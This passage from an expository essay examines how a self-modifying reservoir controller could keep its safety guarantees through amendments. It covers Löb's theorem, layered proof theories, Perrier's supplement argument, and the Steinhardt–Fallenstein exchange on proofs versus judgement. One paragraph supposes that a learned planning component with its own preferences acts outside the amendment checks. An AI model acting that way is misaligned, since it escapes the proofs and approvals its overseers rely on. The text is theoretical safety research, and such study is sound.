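The charter could reduce this drawback by allowing changes to the core through a harder procedure, such as one that requires every operator's consent and a ten-year wait. That procedure is then the real core. If nobody can amend it, its mistakes are permanent, though the engineers will need it less often. If people can use it to amend itself, the controller is again using a rule to judge that rule's replacement.

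A core also controls only the changes that pass through it. If the controller learned its methods from data, the engineers might not know everything the learned part does. It could contain a planning process with its own preferences about how the controller should develop. That process might act through the gates or other machines without submitting an amendment, and a proof about the header would not cover those actions.

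### Does self-modification always need a fixed part?

In *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, Perrier (2026) argues that self-modification is always one part of a system acting on another, so the part making the change must stay fixed at least during the change. Perrier calls this fixed part a supplement, a term from the philosopher Jacques Derrida. Perrier concludes that if a system can also modify its supplement, its identity over time depends on which features an outside observer chooses to treat as essential.

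This argument supports having a fixed part during each replacement, but it does not show that the reservoir needs a permanent header, because a different part can be fixed each time. In Milawa, for example, the current checker stays fixed while it examines the next one, which then takes over.

Perrier's mathematics represents three things as linear operators on a space of possible states. U is the update, D is the set of tests by which the system tells its features apart, and R is its description of itself. Two operators commute if applying them in either order gives the same result, and [U, D] stands for the difference UD − DU, which is zero when they commute. Perrier defines a supplement as anything that commutes with U. The main theorem states that if R is built from D and from operators that commute with U, then

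[U, R] = A₁[U, D]B₁ + A₂[U, D]B₂ + …

for some operators A₁, B₁ and so on. If U and D fail to commute, U and R usually fail to commute as well, unless the terms cancel or vanish. The theorem describes how a disturbance spreads from the tests to the self-description. That self-modification needs a fixed part comes from Perrier's informal argument and the definition of a supplement.

The condition that U and D do not commute is also a poor sign that an amendment has changed the tests. Take three charters:

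- Charter 1 has a range of 2–8 metres.
- Charter 2 has a range of 3–7 metres.
- Charter 3 allows no amendments.

Let D multiply each state by its charter's number, and let U turn charter 1 into charter 2 and leave the other two charters unchanged. Starting from charter 1, applying D and then U gives 1 × charter 2, while applying U and then D gives 2 × charter 2. D and U therefore do not commute, even though U, like amendment A, changes only the operating range.

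In this example, U and D both preserve the distinction between charter 3 and the other two. If R equals D, the system satisfies Perrier's definition of unconditional identity. Perrier acknowledges that the algebra does not by itself rule out such a distinction. But the paper's conclusion describes strong self-modification as the case in which no such distinction exists unconditionally, which is more than the theorems establish.

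### Approval from outside

The engineers can prove a charter safe before they install it if they reason in a stronger theory than the controller does. Take the charter with the relative standard, under which T must prove that a new text meets two conditions: its clause 1 is safe while in force, and its clause 2 is no more permissive than the original. The engineers can then argue in T(1):

1. The original charter meets both conditions. The first follows from facts about the gates and the inflow, and the second is trivial.
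2. Suppose the charter in force meets both. By the second condition, the original clause 2 would also have accepted the evidence for whatever text comes next. T therefore proves that the next text meets both conditions.
3. By the axioms of T(1), whatever T proves is true, so the next text does meet both conditions.
4. By induction, every charter that is ever in force meets both, and the water never passes 9 metres.

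This one proof covers an endless series of amendments, including A, B and C. That claim is an inference from the layered theories described earlier, but Davis and Myreen gave Milawa similar support by proving it sound in HOL4.

A proof of this kind would be less useful for the original clause 2. T(1) proves Safe(N), which gives the engineers a reason to trust the rule, but the controller would still refuse A and B because its own test requires a proof in T.

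The controller cannot repeat the engineers' argument in T, because step 3 requires the soundness of T. If the engineers approved amendment D and installed T(1) as the new standard of proof, the controller could follow their old argument and endorse a rule that relies on T. But its own rule would then accept proofs in T(1), and endorsing another such rule would require T(2). However often the engineers raise the standard, the controller cannot use its own theory to endorse a later rule that relies on the same theory.

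Parties who build an agent together are in the same position as the engineers. Suppose an upstream town and a downstream town jointly build the controller. They don't have to use the same theory, as long as each can prove in its own theory that the charter is safe. If the charter's safety implies the consistency of T, a town that accepts only what T proves cannot approve the charter, so each town has to accept at least one thing that the controller cannot prove.

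The towns must also decide who will approve later rules. If they keep this power, they can approve D whenever they both trust the stronger theory, and the controller only has to check their signatures. The controller's safety then depends on the towns' judgement, including their ability to understand the controller after its revisions. If they give up this power, the controller can still make the changes that the relative standard allows, but it can't adopt a stronger theory.

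The engineers and the towns have no proof that T(1) is sound, except in a stronger theory. They have to accept their own strongest theory without proof, as Rogers's agent accepts T.

### Does the obstacle matter for realistic agents?

The difficulties so far may come from requiring the agent to act only on proofs. The abstract of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* attributes the difficulty to constructing the formalism "in the most straightforward way". In the discussion of Rogers's post, Demski noted that the original paper claims only that Löb's theorem naively seems to present an obstacle. A controller that used ordinary engineering judgement would probably approve B at once, since an extra requirement can hardly let in a more dangerous amendment.

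Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student, raised this objection in the comments on *the inefficiency of theoretical discovery*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He found it implausible that human reasoning runs into Löb's theorem and saw no concrete example of a practical system that would. Programmers routinely verify complicated programs, although no method works for every program. An agent could likewise choose replacements it knows how to verify.

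Steinhardt's example of such a method divides the possible states into a finite number of groups. For the reservoir, the groups could be half-metre bands of water level. For each band, the engineers list every band the water might reach within an hour under the new gate program. If no sequence of these movements leads past 9 metres, the program is safe. The method will not approve an unsafe program if the list is complete, but it may reject some safe ones because the list can include movements that never happen.

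Fallenstein replied that research on the obstacle started from the requirement that each modification come with a proof. Suppose a first AI system builds a second, and so on up to the millionth, whose design principles nobody understands at the outset. No one can inspect the millionth system in advance, so one has to argue that it will be safe because each system builds only safe successors. Fallenstein observed that Steinhardt already relied on this kind of argument when he assumed that a system which changes only with proof would remain safe. The obstacle is that the first system can't make the same argument about its successors.

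The reservoir example supports Fallenstein on this point. The half-metre bands are enough to verify amendment F, which ends all further amendment, because the engineers have the complete gate program. They are not enough to verify A under the original clause 2, because the later gate programs do not exist yet. The example also shows that Löb's theorem can matter even when an agent keeps its basic standards of reasoning, since A changes only the operating range but its safety still depends on what the controller will accept later.

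A broader objection is that people have managed without such proofs. Evolution and culture have changed human thinking many times, and individuals adopt new habits of thought that they believe are better. But Löb's theorem causes trouble for agents whose standards are explicit enough to write down. People don't know exactly what would lead them to believe something, so they can't state the theory whose soundness they would have to prove. Human history is also weak evidence that unproved changes preserve an agent's goals. Many people of earlier centuries would find modern values appalling, so from their point of view the process may have failed. The controller has to keep the flood line through every change, so it would fail at its task if it survived as a different kind of controller.

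Fallenstein's main argument for proofs is about the number of changes an agent might make. Suppose a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain tries to become superintelligent while preserving his values, and considers billions of mostly small modifications. Fallenstein expected one of two outcomes if the emulation relied on careful human reasoning. It might end up with very different values or stop working. Alternatively, it might calculate how much confidence each change requires, find that it could not reach that level, and make far fewer changes.

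To keep the total risk of a billion changes below 5 percent, the average risk per change must be below one in 20 billion. Human judgement is unlikely to be that reliable, but statistical tests can be for a narrow question. If an amendment causes no floods in about 7,900 random simulated storms, the engineers can rule out a flood rate of 0.3 percent or more with a one in 20 billion chance of error. But an amendment that causes a flood in 0.01 percent of storms would still pass about 45 percent of the time, and a mistake in the simulator could affect all billion tests.

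Proofs can also share a mistake, such as a false axiom about the river. But with proofs, the risk does not grow with the number of changes. If the axioms are true and the checker works, the billionth proof is as reliable as the first, whereas each new act of judgement can go wrong in its own way. A series of amendments like D is less alarming than it looks for the same reason. T(1), T(2) and T(3) are all sound if T is, so an agent that adopts them one after another takes the risk that T is unsound only once.

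Fallenstein's argument is much weaker for an agent that changes rarely. If the engineers expect thirty amendments in a century and accept a 5 percent total risk of a mistake, each amendment can have a risk of about one in 600, which careful review might achieve. They would need to be stricter about amendments to the revision rule, because replacing the review with a less reliable one may raise the risk of every later amendment above one in 600.
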